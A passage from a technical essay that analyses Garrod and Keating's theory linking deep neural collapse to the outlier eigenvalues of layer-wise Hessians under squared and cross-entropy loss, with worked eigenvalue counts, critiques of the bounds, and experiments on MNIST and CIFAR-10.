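Moving along the eigenvector u_c ⊗ v_k adds a multiple of u_c v_kᵀ to W, which raises output c for examples of class k and doesn't affect examples of other classes. There are K² such eigenvectors, one for each pair of an output and a class. The squared loss penalises errors in all outputs equally, so steps of the same size along any of these eigenvectors raise the loss by the same amount.

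To find ρ, start with the penalty. Doubling one weight matrix and halving the next leaves the output as it was, so the penalty is smallest when the sizes are balanced. At the optimum, H and all L weight matrices have the same K nonzero singular values, each equal to some number s. The network's output is γ times the label for every example, and because Y contains n copies of each label, this requires s^(L+1) = γ√n. The loss becomes

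```
ℒ = ½(1 − γ)²  +  ½ K (L + 1) λ s²
```

The first term pulls γ towards 1 and the second pulls it towards 0. Setting the derivative with respect to γ to zero gives

```
1 = γ + Kλ n^(1/(L+1)) γ^(−(L−1)/(L+1))
```

For small λ this has two solutions, and the larger one is the global optimum. In the Hessian, AᵀA contributes a factor s² for every later weight matrix, and the average of hhᵀ contributes one for H and for every earlier weight matrix, divided by Kn. The layer's own matrix is the only one missing, so

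```
ρ = s^(2L) / (Kn)  =  (1/K) n^(−1/(L+1)) γ^(2L/(L+1))
```

Garrod and Keating's main experiment has L = 4, K = 4, n = 40 and λ = 5 × 10⁻⁵, with 65 features per layer. Here 40^(1/5) is 2.09, so γ = 1 − 0.0004 = 0.9996, and each matrix has singular values of 1.446. The layers then compare as follows:

| Layer | Eigenvalue of AᵀA | Eigenvalue of the average of hhᵀ | Product ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
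| 1 | 9.14 | 0.013 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 4.37 | 0.027 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 2.09 | 0.057 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.119 | 0.12 |

The class means grow from layer to layer while the effect of the remaining weights shrinks, and the two trends cancel exactly. The Hessian of a middle layer has 4,225 eigenvalues, of which 16 equal about 0.12 and the rest are zero. The threshold for λ in this setting is about 0.025, which is about 500 times the value Garrod and Keating used.

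In the formula, ρ depends on the number of examples per class, but this dependence is an artefact. With 5,000 examples per class instead of 40, ρ would drop from 0.12 to 0.045, because H has a column for every example and the penalty on H therefore grows with the dataset. Ordinary training has no such penalty on H.

When so many eigenvalues are exactly equal, the cause is usually a symmetry, and relabeling the classes leaves this model unchanged. Arjevani's symmetry argument yields repeated eigenvalues without assuming collapse, so repetition alone is not evidence of collapse. Arjevani's small networks also have clusters of positive eigenvalues whose number doesn't depend on the number of classes. The collapsed model cannot reproduce these clusters, since all its eigenvalues other than the K² outliers are exactly zero.

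### Papyan's groups and the weight matrices

Garrod and Keating next split the layer-wise Hessian the way Papyan split G. Under squared loss, the vectors to group are the gradients of each output on each example, A_c ⊗ h, where A_c is the row of A for output c. They average these over the examples of a class, and then over all K outputs. The correct label, which Papyan set apart, stays in, because under squared loss its contribution is as large as the others. With ū for the sum of u₁ to u_K, the parts at the optimum are:

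| Part | Directions it spans | Nonzero eigenvalues | With K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G_class | ū ⊗ v_k | K | 4 |
| G_cross | (u₁ − u_c) ⊗ v_k | K(K − 1) | 12 |
| G_within | none | 0 | 0 |

G_within is zero, as in any layer with collapsed features. The other two parts occupy orthogonal directions, so subtracting one leaves the other unchanged. Within the model, knockouts therefore avoid the ambiguity that overlapping parts would cause.

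The matching counts are weaker evidence than they seem. When all K² eigenvalues are equal, subtracting ρ times the projection onto any K-dimensional subspace of their eigenspace removes exactly K outliers, even if that subspace is unrelated to the class means.

The squared-loss theorem reproduces the number of outliers in each part, but there is also a mismatch in the K directions that make up G_class. Moving along ū ⊗ v_k raises all K outputs equally for examples of class k, and such a change has zero curvature under cross-entropy. These directions therefore could not produce an outlier in Papyan's networks, where the K large outliers come from contrasting the correct class with the wrong ones.

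The weight matrices fit Papyan's measurements better. At the optimum,

```
W = s × ( u₁v₁ᵀ + … + u_K v_Kᵀ )
```

so W has rank K, and it turns the mean of each class in one layer into the mean of the same class in the next. In the setting above, a 65 × 65 weight matrix has four singular values of 1.446 and 61 that are zero. As in Papyan's formula for the weights, division by a small decay coefficient turns a tiny error into sizeable weights. The remaining error, 1 − γ, is 0.00042, and dividing it by Kλ = 0.0002 gives 2.09. A further factor of 0.69 brings it to 1.446.

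The model fits the backpropagated errors less well. It gives their second-moment matrix K nonzero eigenvalues, while Papyan reported K² outliers. Garrod and Keating suggest that the choice of loss may explain the difference, but changing the loss can't be enough if the head is linear. Every error is then a linear combination of the K rows of a product of weight matrices, so no loss can produce more than K nonzero eigenvalues. To get K², the head needs a nonlinearity such as a ReLU, which can send different classes through different units.

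### ReLU layers

*Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse* (2022) had already shown, for a head with two weight matrices, that the optimum still has an orthogonal frame when a ReLU is added. Garrod and Keating extend the idea to L layers. They ask which solution has the lowest loss among those where all features in a class coincide and the class means form an orthogonal frame before and after every ReLU.

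A weight matrix can scale an orthogonal frame of class means by at most its K-th largest singular value. For a matrix of given total size and rank K, that value is largest when all K singular values are equal. A ReLU replaces negative entries with zero, so it can only shrink the means. The best collapsed solutions are therefore the optima of the linear model in which the features between head layers are non-negative and so unchanged by the ReLUs. All the formulas for the layer-wise Hessian and the weights then carry over.

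Súkeník and colleagues proved that collapse is optimal in the ReLU model, but only for two classes. With more classes, other solutions can achieve a lower loss, so the theorem's formulas describe a ReLU network only if training finds a collapsed solution.

A more technical problem is that the proof takes the ReLU's slope at zero to be 1. Two non-negative vectors are orthogonal only if no unit is active in both, so in the exact solution each hidden unit responds to at most one class and outputs exactly zero for all the others. A change that raises output c for examples of a different class k switches on units that were at zero, and the loss rises. The opposite change pushes those units below zero, where the next ReLU blocks the effect. With a slope of 0 at zero, which common software uses, a layer in the middle of the head would have K outliers instead of K².

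In practice, training seems to approach the solution from the side where the proof's choice of slope is right. Garrod and Keating observed that the features of their ReLU model quickly became non-negative, and that the class means formed an orthogonal frame plus a shared offset that kept the entries from going negative. The offset decayed slowly, and units slightly above zero have a slope of 1, so the count of K² describes a network approaching the solution better than it describes the solution itself.

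Because the ReLUs don't change the features, the theorem also predicts equally complete collapse in every layer of the head. Real networks usually collapse more in later layers. *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse* found that a model needs a nonlinearity that changes the features to reproduce this pattern.

### From one layer to the whole network

The Hessian of the whole head includes blocks that link different layers. Garrod and Keating show that, as regularisation weakens, the block for two layers l and m approaches

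```
ρ × Σ_c Σ_k ( u_c ⊗ v_k in layer l ) ( u_c ⊗ v_k in layer m )ᵀ
```

This leaves out only the E part of the Hessian. By the formulas above, that part's nonzero singular values in such a block all equal λ, which is 0.00005 in the worked setting, compared with 0.12 for the part shown.

The head as a whole then has K² nonzero eigenvalues again, each equal to Lρ, rather than LK², a separate set for each layer. This is because raising output c for the examples of class k has the same effect on the network's behaviour whichever layer does it. Moving all L layers together adds up their effects, while a combination in which the layers cancel one another leaves the output and the loss unchanged. In the worked setting, 64 layer-wise eigenvalues of 0.12 combine into 16 of 0.48. This is a good explanation of why the spectrum of a deep network could resemble that of a single layer.

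The last step adds the feature map, about whose Hessian the model has no information. Suppose it has L₀ layers, and let x = L₀/L. Garrod and Keating assume that every block of the full Hessian, for each pair of layers, has about the same size, measured by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. They rescale the full Hessian and the head's Hessian so that the squared eigenvalues of each sum to 1, and apply Weyl's inequality, which limits how far eigenvalues can move when one adds another matrix. For each eigenvalue,

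```
| (1 + x) λ_full − λ_head |  ≤  √( x² + 2x )
```

As the head gets deeper without limit, x goes to zero, and the full Hessian inherits the K² outliers of the head.

The limit is far from any network in use. With K = 10, the head's 100 equal eigenvalues are each 0.1 after rescaling, since 100 × 0.1² = 1. For the bound to fall below 0.1, x must be less than 0.005, so the head must be about 200 times as deep as the feature map. In their experiments with real images, Garrod and Keating added four layers to ResNet-20, which has 20 layers. This gives x = 5 and a bound of 5.9, which is 59 times the size of the eigenvalues it is meant to locate.

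Garrod and Keating would count the layers differently. They end the feature map at the first layer where the network is flexible enough for the model to apply and assign all later layers to the head, which might therefore include part of ResNet-20. But even if the feature map were only the first of the 24 layers, the bound would be 0.30. The required ratio also grows as roughly 2K², where K is the number of classes, and reaches about 20,000 for 100 classes.

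The conclusion can still be true even though the bound is loose. The bound covers the worst case, in which the feature map's whole contribution falls on a single eigenvalue. With x = 5, if that contribution were spread evenly over more than 3,500 eigenvalues, no outlier would move by more than 0.1, and large networks have enough eigenvalues for this. The proof doesn't use this possible spreading, so for realistic depths the step from head to full network is supported by measurements, not by the theorem.

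As L grows, collapse also requires a smaller λ. Every added layer adds to the penalty, so in a very deep head collapse has a lower regularised loss than the all-zero solution only if λ is below roughly 1/(KL). A head 200 times as deep as ResNet-20 would have 4,000 layers and need λ below 0.000025, a twentieth of the main value in the image experiments. The limit holds for squared loss and linear layers but doesn't carry over to cross-entropy, where Garrod and colleagues find that deeper heads increasingly favour solutions of lower rank than collapse.

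### Do the blocks have equal size?

They do within the collapsed head, as the constant ρ shows. Garrod and Keating offer an intuition for the feature map. If the network's output scales with the product of the layers' sizes, the penalty on their sum favours equal sizes, which suggests equal Hessian blocks. They leave a closer examination to future work and note that the result agrees with Papyan's measurements.

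The intuition does not cover batch normalisation, which ResNets normally contain. When batch normalisation follows a weight matrix, doubling the weights leaves the output unchanged and divides the Hessian block for those weights by four. The size of the block then depends on the norm of the weights, not on a balance between layers.

Measurements on other networks are mixed. *Hessian based analysis of SGD for Deep Nets* (2019) followed ReLU networks with two hidden layers and compared how much each layer contributes to the Hessian's eigenvectors, adjusted for layer size. On an easy problem, the output layer always contributed most. On a hard one, it contributed most at first, but all the layers ended up nearly equal. *Why Transformers Need Adam* (2024) compared the eigenvalue distributions of individual blocks and found them similar across the layers of convolutional networks but very different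 across those of BERT, a transformer for text. This suggests that the assumption is safer for image classifiers than for transformers, although the paper compared BERT with the convolutional VGG16 at initialisation, and similar distributions are not quite the same as equal sizes.

The blocks that link different layers matter just as much, because without them the head would have LK² outliers. *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, in a network with one hidden layer and cross-entropy loss, training gradually erases the initial pattern in the block between the two layers. By contrast, Granziol and Juarev found that such blocks mattered a great deal in their tests on language models.

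### Experiments on the model

Garrod and Keating trained the linear model by gradient descent in the setting above and examined the third layer, though they report the same behaviour in every layer. The eigenvalues of that layer's Hessian started close to zero. The top 16 soon separated from the rest and much later converged to a common value. The 2024 version reported the same order of events with three classes, five layers and nine outliers. This helps in interpreting real spectra, because a visible gap appears well before the state that the theorem describes.

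They then subtracted each part of the Hessian in turn. After 50,000 epochs, subtracting G_cross removed 12 of the 16 outliers and subtracting G_class removed four. Subtracting G_within had no effect. The ReLU model gave the same counts after a million epochs.

ReLU greatly slowed the final convergence. In the 2024 runs, the ReLU model's nine outliers moved closer together but were still unequal after a million epochs, although the singular values of the weights had already become equal. The later version follows its ReLU model's weights for three million epochs, compared with 50,000 for the linear model.

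To test the predicted eigenvectors, Garrod and Keating multiplied each vector u_c ⊗ v_k by the measured Hessian and took the squared cosine of the angle between the result and the original vector. An exact eigenvector scores 1. In the linear model, the scores started low and rose close to 1 early in training.

This score drops clearly when a vector lies partly outside the space of the outliers, but it barely drops when a vector mixes eigenvectors with similar eigenvalues. If the outliers are equal and half of a vector's squared length lies outside their space, where the curvature is zero, the score is 0.5. An equal mixture of two true eigenvectors with eigenvalues of 0.10 and 0.12 still scores 0.99. High scores therefore confirm that pairs of class means span the space of the outliers, which nobody had predicted before, but they do not show that each pair is a separate eigenvector. At the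 exact optimum, there is no unique set of eigenvectors for the pairs to match, because any combination of eigenvectors with the same eigenvalue is also an eigenvector.

### Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10

For real images, Garrod and Keating used ResNet-20 as the feature map, followed by four linear layers of width 64. They trained with squared loss on 5,000 images per class, in batches of 10,000 to stay close to full gradient descent. Training lasted 4,000 epochs on MNIST and 5,000 on CIFAR-10, far longer than usual. To match the theory, they penalised the features directly, with a coefficient of 10⁻⁷, and the weights of the head with a coefficient of 5 × 10⁻⁴. The second coefficient is 5,000 times the first, and this factor equals n, the number of images per class. In the model, this ratio cancels n from the formulas, so the 100 outliers should all lie near 1/K = 0.1.

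On both datasets, the full layer-wise Hessian for the third layer of the head had 100 outliers, as predicted. Subtracting G_cross left 10 and subtracting G_class left 90, also as predicted. The outliers were nearly equal. On MNIST, their spread became very small during training, and the predicted singular vectors of the weights emerged quickly. CIFAR-10 was noisier and converged less fully. Garrod and Keating attribute this to CIFAR-10 being harder to fit, which makes the assumption of free features less accurate.

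They also tracked the effective rank, a count that gives small eigenvalues less weight. It is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues after scaling them to sum to 1. A hundred equal eigenvalues have an effective rank of 100, whereas ten eigenvalues of 1 and ninety of 0.1 have one of 57. On MNIST, the effective rank of the layer-wise Hessian rose towards 100, while that of the weight matrix fell towards 10. The Hessian result is more informative because it shows that the outliers became similar in size and did not split into a large group and a mini-bulk.

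These networks were designed to resemble the model closely, with a linear head, squared loss and a penalty on the features. Garrod and Keating report the same behaviour in a further experiment that used ReLU layers in the head and ordinary weight decay with a coefficient of 5 × 10⁻³, which is better evidence that the theory applies outside the model. As in the other runs, however, they measured the Hessian for a single layer of the added head, where the theory is strongest, and not for the 20 layers of the ResNet.

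## Cross-entropy loss and the number of outliers

For ten classes, the squared-loss theorem gives 100 equal outliers in each layer of the head. Garrod and Keating's corresponding theorem for cross-entropy, with the same linear head, gives a few large outliers and many small ones, as in the networks that Papyan measured, but the total is 81 instead of 100.

### Curvature that depends on the class

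The two losses differ in S, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs. The identity matrix of squared loss gives every change in the outputs the same curvature. Under cross-entropy, S depends on the predicted probabilities, and therefore on the class. For an example of class 1 with p = (0.9, 0.05, 0.05),

```
S = |  0.09    −0.045   −0.045  |
    | −0.045    0.0475  −0.0025 |
    | −0.045   −0.0025   0.0475 |
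```

This matrix has eigenvalue 0.135 along (2, −1, −1), which raises the correct output relative to the other two. The eigenvalue is 0.05 along (0, 1, −1), which raises one wrong output and lowers the other, and zero along (1, 1, 1).

Papyan's logistic-regression model has the same two nonzero curvatures. If q is the probability of the correct class and ε is the probability of each wrong class, the curvatures are Kqε, which occurs once, and ε, which occurs K − 2 times. Their ratio is Kq, which is 2.7 in the example. With ten classes, the ratio is 9 at the same confidence and approaches 10 as q approaches 1.

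This split exists even when the wrong classes are not equally likely. *Fast Gauss-Newton for Multiclass Cross-Entropy* (2026) writes the loss as log(1 + eˢ), where s compares the combined wrong outputs with the correct one. Differentiating this twice gives one term along the direction that separates the true class from the rest, and another equal to 1 − q times the covariance among the wrong classes. If the two wrong classes in the example had probabilities 0.09 and 0.01 instead of 0.05 each, the nonzero eigenvalue of the second term would fall from 0.05 to 0.018. Networks rarely confuse classes evenly, so the small outliers of a real network should be more spread out than those of a symmetric model.

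The dependence on class also changes the algebra. With A for the product of the later weight matrices and h_c for the feature vector of class c, the layer-wise Hessian of a collapsed linear head is

```
average over c of   Aᵀ S_c A  ⊗  h_c h_cᵀ
```

When S_c is the identity, the left factor comes out of the average, leaving the single Kronecker product in the squared-loss theorem. Under cross-entropy, S_c has a different high-curvature direction for each class, paired with that class's features, so the average no longer factorises.

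### Three groups of eigenvalues

In the collapsed solution under cross-entropy, the output for class c is γf_c, where f_c is the label with its mean subtracted. The vectors f₁ to f_K form a simplex frame, and so do the class means in every layer of the head. The correct output exceeds the others by γ, which Garrod and Keating write as α, so

```
q = e^γ / (e^γ + K − 1)          ε = 1 / (e^γ + K − 1)
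```

The regularisation strength λ determines γ, which is the larger solution of

```
λ n^(1/(L+1))  =  γ^((L−1)/(L+1)) / (e^γ + K − 1)
```

Let Π be the sum of all the f_c f_cᵀ, the matrix that subtracts the mean from a list of K numbers. For a confident network, S_c is approximately qε(K f_c f_cᵀ + Π). Substituting this into the average, and leaving out a rotation that does not affect the eigenvalues, gives

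```
layer-wise Hessian  ≈  β × [ Σ_c (f_c ⊗ f_c)(f_c ⊗ f_c)ᵀ  +  (1/K) Π ⊗ Π ]

β  =  e^γ (γ√n)^(2L/(L+1)) / ( n (e^γ + K − 1)² )
```

The term with Π ⊗ Π puts (K − 1)² eigenvalues at β/K. The sum over classes lifts K of them much higher and leaves the others where they are:

| Eigenvalue | How many | With K = 10 | Effect of a step in this direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 1 | 1 at β | raises the correct output for every class |
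| β(K − 1)/K | K − 1 | 9 at 0.9β | raises the correct output for some classes and lowers it for others |
| β/K | K² − 3K + 1 | 71 at 0.1β | shifts the wrong outputs relative to one another |

The remaining eigenvalues are zero. Each nonzero eigenvalue equals (β/K)(1 + (K − 1)x), where x is the fraction of a step's squared effect on the outputs that lies along the steep directions of the classes concerned. This fraction is 1 for the top eigenvector and 0 for the smallest group. For the middle group, it is 8/9 when there are ten classes, because raising the correct output for one class slightly disturbs the wrong outputs of others.

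Garrod and Keating keep only the leading term for large γ, but the number of outliers does not depend on this approximation. With the exact S_c, the ratio of the top eigenvalue to the smallest nonzero one is Kq instead of K. A collapsed ten-class network with q = 0.5 would have a ratio of 5, and one still guessing at random would have 81 equal eigenvalues. The groups of eigenvalues therefore separate as the network becomes confident.

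The formula for β becomes much simpler after one more step, which the paper does not take. Substituting the equation for γ cancels every power of n and leaves

```
β = λ γ q
```

With the settings of the earlier worked example (λ = 0.00005, n = 40 and L = 4) but ten classes, γ is about 10.6 and β about 0.00053, so the three groups lie at 0.00053, 0.00048 and 0.000053. Squared loss with the same settings gives 100 eigenvalues of about 0.048. Reducing λ hardly affects that value, but β shrinks almost in proportion to λ because γ grows only logarithmically.

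### The missing eigenvectors

For the smallest group, Garrod and Keating list the antisymmetric eigenvectors f_a ⊗ f_b − f_b ⊗ f_a (up to the same rotation), but these do not span the whole group. Antisymmetric combinations of vectors from a space of K − 1 dimensions span (K − 1)(K − 2)/2 dimensions, which for ten classes is 36 of the group's 71.

The other 35 eigenvectors are symmetric. For any four different classes a, b, c and d, one of them is

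```
(f_a − f_b) ⊗ (f_c − f_d)  +  (f_c − f_d) ⊗ (f_a − f_b)
```

It is orthogonal to f_k ⊗ f_k for every class k, because no class belongs to both pairs, so the sum over classes in the Hessian has no effect on it. The omission does not affect the theorem's eigenvalues or their multiplicities, but an experiment that tested only the listed eigenvectors would leave half the small outliers unchecked.

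### Why averaging first loses the groups

*Dissecting Hessian* (2020) explains the structure of layer-wise Hessians with a "decoupling conjecture" that each one is approximately the Kronecker product of two separately averaged factors. The paper proves that the output factor has approximately rank K − 1 in two-layer networks with random weights, so one source of the number of outliers is present before training begins.

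In the collapsed model, separate averaging gives the right rank and total curvature but the wrong distribution of eigenvalues. The averages of S_c and f_c f_cᵀ are both proportional to Π, so their product has 81 equal eigenvalues of 0.2β. These sum to 16.2β, which matches the sum of the true spectrum, (1 + 9 × 0.9 + 71 × 0.1)β. Separate averaging loses the link between each class's features and its own steep direction, in this model as in KFAC.

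### A solution with fewer outliers

Training can reach the state the theorem describes, but that state is usually not the global minimum. *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias* (Garrod and Keating, 2024) proves that collapse cannot be the global minimum of the cross-entropy model if there are at least four classes and three layers, or at least six classes and two layers. The counterexample groups the classes into pairs and gives the two classes in each pair opposite features. Its output matrix has rank K/2, instead of the K − 1 of collapse, which lowers the penalty on the weights.

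With ten classes, each Kronecker factor then spans only five dimensions, so a layer has at most 25 outliers. The same calculation for this solution gives five large outliers and 20 small ones, with the large ones about 4 times the size of the small ones. In a two-layer model with ten classes, Garrod and Keating show one run that converged to collapse and another that converged to the paired solution. Counting the outliers would show which solution a network had found.

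Collapse persists because, with weak enough regularisation, it remains a critical point with no direction of negative curvature. Garrod and Keating also show that, as the network gets wider, the dimension of the set of collapsed solutions grows faster than that of the set of lower-rank solutions. They offer this as a heuristic reason why training so often ends in collapse.

### An upper limit of K(K − 1)

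Garrod and Keating attribute the gap between their 81 outliers and Papyan's 100 to the activation function. They cite *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model* (Dang, Tran and colleagues, 2024), which proves that the class means become orthogonal with ReLU features. The means then span K dimensions instead of K − 1, which, according to Garrod and Keating, raises the rank of the Hessian to the value observed in practice.

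Orthogonal features do add outliers, but they cannot bring the total to K². The limit of K(K − 1) for a collapsed last layer also holds for all the collapsed layers taken together, by a short argument that neither Papyan nor Garrod and Keating make. Suppose that the features entering some layer have collapsed. All examples of class c then have the same output derivatives J_c with respect to the weights of that layer and all later ones, and the same curvature matrix S_c. For those weights,

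```
G = (1/K) × ( J₁ᵀ S₁ J₁ + … + J_Kᵀ S_K J_K )
```

Adding the same constant to all outputs doesn't change the softmax, so each S_c has a zero eigenvalue along (1, …, 1) and rank at most K − 1. A sum of K such terms has at most K(K − 1) nonzero eigenvalues, or 90 for ten classes. This bound doesn't depend on the activation function, the arrangement of the class means or the network's confidence. Further outliers could come only from incomplete collapse, the weights of earlier layers or the E part of the Hessian.

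Orthogonal features reach this limit. If the class means entering the last layer are r times the orthogonal unit vectors v₁ to v_K, then

```
G = (r²/K) × ( S₁ ⊗ v₁v₁ᵀ + … + S_K ⊗ v_Kv_Kᵀ )
```

The terms occupy separate directions, so the spectrum consists of the eigenvalues of every S_c, multiplied by r²/K. There are K large outliers equal to r²qε and K(K − 2) small ones equal to r²ε/K. Their ratio is Kq, which approaches K as the network becomes more confident. Papyan's theorem for logistic regression gives the same counts, and its ratio tends to the same value when the signal is strong.

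With ten classes, changing from a simplex to an orthogonal frame thus adds nine small outliers. Dang and colleagues' result fits this, because the last-layer weights align with the centred class means. The features gain a dimension, while the output side keeps K − 1. The lengths of their class means also depend on the number of examples per class, so classes of unequal size should split the K large outliers further.

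*Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps* (2021) provides independent evidence for the lost dimension. It adapts its formulas for the rank of the Hessian to cross-entropy by replacing K with K − 1 throughout. The adapted formulas matched the measured ranks exactly on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### The counts for ten classes

| Count | Setting | Large outliers | Small outliers | Total |
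|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papyan, schematic | summary of measured spectra | 1 + 9 | 90 | 100 |
| Papyan, theorem | logistic regression on Gaussian classes | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| Garrod and Keating, squared loss | collapse, orthogonal frame | 100, all equal | none | 100 |
| Garrod and Keating, cross-entropy | collapse, simplex frame | 1 + 9 | 71 | 81 |
| Calculation above | cross-entropy, collapse, orthogonal frame | 10 | 80 | 90 |
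| Calculation above | cross-entropy, paired solution | 5 | 20 | 25 |

Both totals are 100 only by coincidence. Ten of the squared-loss outliers lie along directions with no curvature under cross-entropy, and Papyan's 100 comes from a schematic in which he treats K(K − 1) and K² as interchangeable for brevity.

Papyan's measurements are closer to 90. For ten classes, the K eigenvalues he matched to the outliers of G and the K² − 2K he matched to its mini-bulk add up to 90. He attributed to G_same a further K eigenvalues, which were smaller than 10⁻⁴ and fell outside his plots. These must be exactly zero, because G_same adds no new directions to G. He makes a similar slip in his commentary on the logistic-regression model, where he says that each S_c has rank K in general, although his proof shows that every S_c has a zero eigenvalue.

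A smoothed density can hardly distinguish 80 small eigenvalues from 90, so we cannot tell from the existing plots which count is right. A full eigenvalue decomposition could settle this, and it is feasible for a layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs, which has only 4,096 weights. If Garrod and Keating's image experiments were repeated with cross-entropy, there should be about 81 outliers with linear layers and no more than about 90 with ReLU.

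### The single largest eigenvalue

The cross-entropy theorem has a single top eigenvalue, like Papyan's schematic, where he attributes it to the global mean. His attribution carries over to the theorem, because the eigenvector there is the sum of all the f_c ⊗ f_c, which points along the average of the class means of the gradients. The size of the eigenvalue does not carry over. In the theorem it is K/(K − 1) times the next eigenvalue, which makes it 11 per cent larger for ten classes and 1 per cent larger for 100.

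With orthogonal features, even this small gap disappears. If the class means also share a common component, as they often do after a ReLU, the same calculation shows that eigenvalue staying unchanged while the other K − 1 rise above it. Such a symmetric model therefore cannot produce a single distant outlier.

Uneven confusion between classes could change the number of outliers. If the features share a large common part, as in the unembedding layer of a language model, the last layer's outliers follow the eigenvalues of the averaged S. Suppose a ten-class network assigns the correct class a probability of 0.8 for cats and dogs, with the other 0.2 going to the other animal, and a probability of 0.999 for the remaining eight classes. The averaged S then has one eigenvalue of about 0.064, for the contrast between cats and dogs, and all its other eigenvalues are below 0.001.

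## Does neural collapse cause the outliers?

Garrod and Keating call deep neural collapse the source of the outliers, and suggest that controlling collapse could become a practical way to shape a network's curvature. "Source" could mean that every collapsed network has the outliers, that only collapsed networks have them, or that collapse produces them when real networks train. The theorems establish the first of these for the layers that have collapsed, but shaping curvature through collapse would require the third.

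### What an exact spectrum implies

In the last layer, the exact pattern also implies collapse. Suppose a network trained with squared loss fits its labels perfectly. The Hessian of its last layer is the Kronecker product of the K × K identity matrix and the average of hhᵀ, so it has K nonzero eigenvalues for each dimension the features span. The outputs span K dimensions, so the features must span at least K dimensions.

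If the Hessian has only K² nonzero eigenvalues, the features span exactly K dimensions, and the last layer maps that space to the outputs one-to-one. Two examples with the same output must then have the same features, so the features in each class all equal the class mean. If the K² eigenvalues are also equal, the class means have equal lengths and are orthogonal. For this layer, collapse and the exact spectrum are equivalent, so it makes little sense to ask which causes the other.

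Arjevani derives a related result from symmetry, for an unconstrained feature model with one weight matrix and no regularisation. At every minimum, relabelling the classes or shuffling the examples within a class corresponds to a change of the parameters that leaves the curvature the same. These changes force eigenvalues to be equal only if they are rotations or reflections. All of them are rotations or reflections exactly when the features within each class coincide, the centred class means form a simplex frame and the class means have equal lengths. At other minima, the repeated eigenvalues can split.

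### Visible outliers need much less

A network can have clear outliers without collapse. Take two classes with two examples each, and three features:

```
class 1:   (1, 0, a)   and   (1, 0, −a)
class 2:   (0, 1, a)   and   (0, 1, −a)
```

The last layer uses only the first two of the three features, so the training loss is zero for every a. The last layer's Hessian has the eigenvalue ½ four times and a² twice. At a = 0 the features have collapsed, and the K² = 4 outliers are the only nonzero eigenvalues. At a = 0.1 the same four outliers are 50 times as large as the other two eigenvalues. At a = 1 the scatter within classes produces the two largest eigenvalues, and the four from the class structure are no longer outliers.

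Random matrix theory predicts that outliers can appear even when features scatter widely around their class means. Suppose a last layer has 512 incoming features, 50,000 training examples and ten orthogonal class means of equal length, and the features scatter equally in all directions. The threshold of Baik, Ben Arous and Péché also applies when examples outnumber dimensions. Here α is about 0.01, so an outlier appears once a class mean adds about 10 per cent to the variance along its own direction. Each mean adds a tenth of its squared length to that variance, because only a tenth of the examples belong to its class. The squared length of a mean therefore needs only to match the scatter in a single direction, which is about 1/500 of the total. This means the outliers can appear even when a typical example lies 22 times as far from its class mean as that mean is from the origin. Real features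 scatter mostly in a few directions, which makes the requirement stricter, but features that met it would still be far from collapse.

This agrees with Papyan's logistic-regression theorem, in which the inputs never merge, and with the early appearance of outliers in training. So the outliers do not require collapse. A defender of Garrod and Keating can reply that large class means produce the outliers and that collapse is the limit in which only the class means remain. In that limit, the theory gives the eigenvectors as well as the number of outliers, and under squared loss it explains why the outliers' heights become equal. Large class means alone do not determine the eigenvectors or make the heights equal.

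### Merged features without an orthogonal frame

In neural collapse, the features within each class merge and the class means become symmetrically arranged, but one can happen without the other. If the features entering a layer have merged, the layer's Hessian under squared loss has at most K² nonzero eigenvalues, because each of the K classes contributes at most K output directions. The arrangement of the class means determines the number and size of these eigenvalues.

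Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024) proved in *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias* that the symmetrical arrangement is usually not optimal in a deep ReLU head trained with squared loss. Another solution has a lower regularised loss when there are at least six classes and four layers, or ten classes and three layers. If the head has more than three layers, this advantage grows with the number of classes. In the last layer, merging within classes is still optimal.

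The reason is that a product of many matrices is cheaper if it has low rank. To build a matrix with singular values s₁, s₂, … as a product of L matrices, the smallest possible sum of squared weights is

```
L × ( s₁^(2/L) + s₂^(2/L) + … )
```

With L = 10, the sum in the brackets is 10 for ten singular values of 1, but 5.7 for five singular values of 2. As L grows, the sum approaches the number of nonzero singular values.

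For ten classes, the better solution assigns each class a different one of the ten pairs that five objects can form. A hidden unit for each object is active for the four classes whose pairs include it, so the features in the middle of the head span five dimensions instead of ten. The last hidden layer has a unit for each pair. Up to scale, each unit's input is −2 for the class with that unit's pair, 0 for the six classes whose pairs share one object with it, and 2 for the three classes whose pairs share none. The ReLU sets the −2 to 0, which raises the rank from five to ten, so the last layer can fit all ten labels.

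In this construction, a layer whose incoming and outgoing features both span five dimensions has at most 5 × 5 = 25 outliers. The last layer still has 100, in groups of 10, 40 and 50 with heights in the ratio 9 : 4 : 1. Finding K² outliers in the last layer is therefore not enough to show that a network has collapsed in the symmetrical form. One would also need their heights or the number of outliers in an earlier layer.

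### Which solution training reaches

Gradient descent can find either low-rank or collapsed solutions. Súkeník and colleagues saw low-rank solutions in their model and in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, including with ordinary weight decay. Strong weight decay, a high learning rate and narrow layers made low-rank solutions more likely. With weak weight decay, a low learning rate or wide layers, training often ended in collapse even though a solution with lower loss existed. They conclude that networks reach collapse because of an optimisation bias, not because collapse has the lowest loss.

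In their work on the persistence of collapse, Garrod and Keating found the same dependence on width and regularisation under cross-entropy. For ten classes, they calculate that the set of collapsed solutions has fewer dimensions than the set of paired solutions in a narrow network, but up to 1.8 times as many in a very wide one. They also show that the ratio of the two solutions' flatness tends to a constant as regularisation weakens, so collapsed solutions do not keep getting flatter relative to paired ones. However, more training runs do not necessarily converge to the set with more dimensions.

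Real networks can show either outcome. With ResNet-20 and a three-layer linear head, Garrod and Keating obtained an output matrix with four non-negligible singular values on MNIST and three on CIFAR-10. Every weight matrix in such a head has the same rank as the output, so a layer before the last can have at most 16 outliers for MNIST and nine for CIFAR-10. The Hessian experiments that found 100 outliers used the same feature map and a linear head of the same width, but with squared loss, a tenth of the regularisation and one more layer in the head. The 100 outliers therefore depend on those training conditions as well as on the number of classes.

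### Softmax codes

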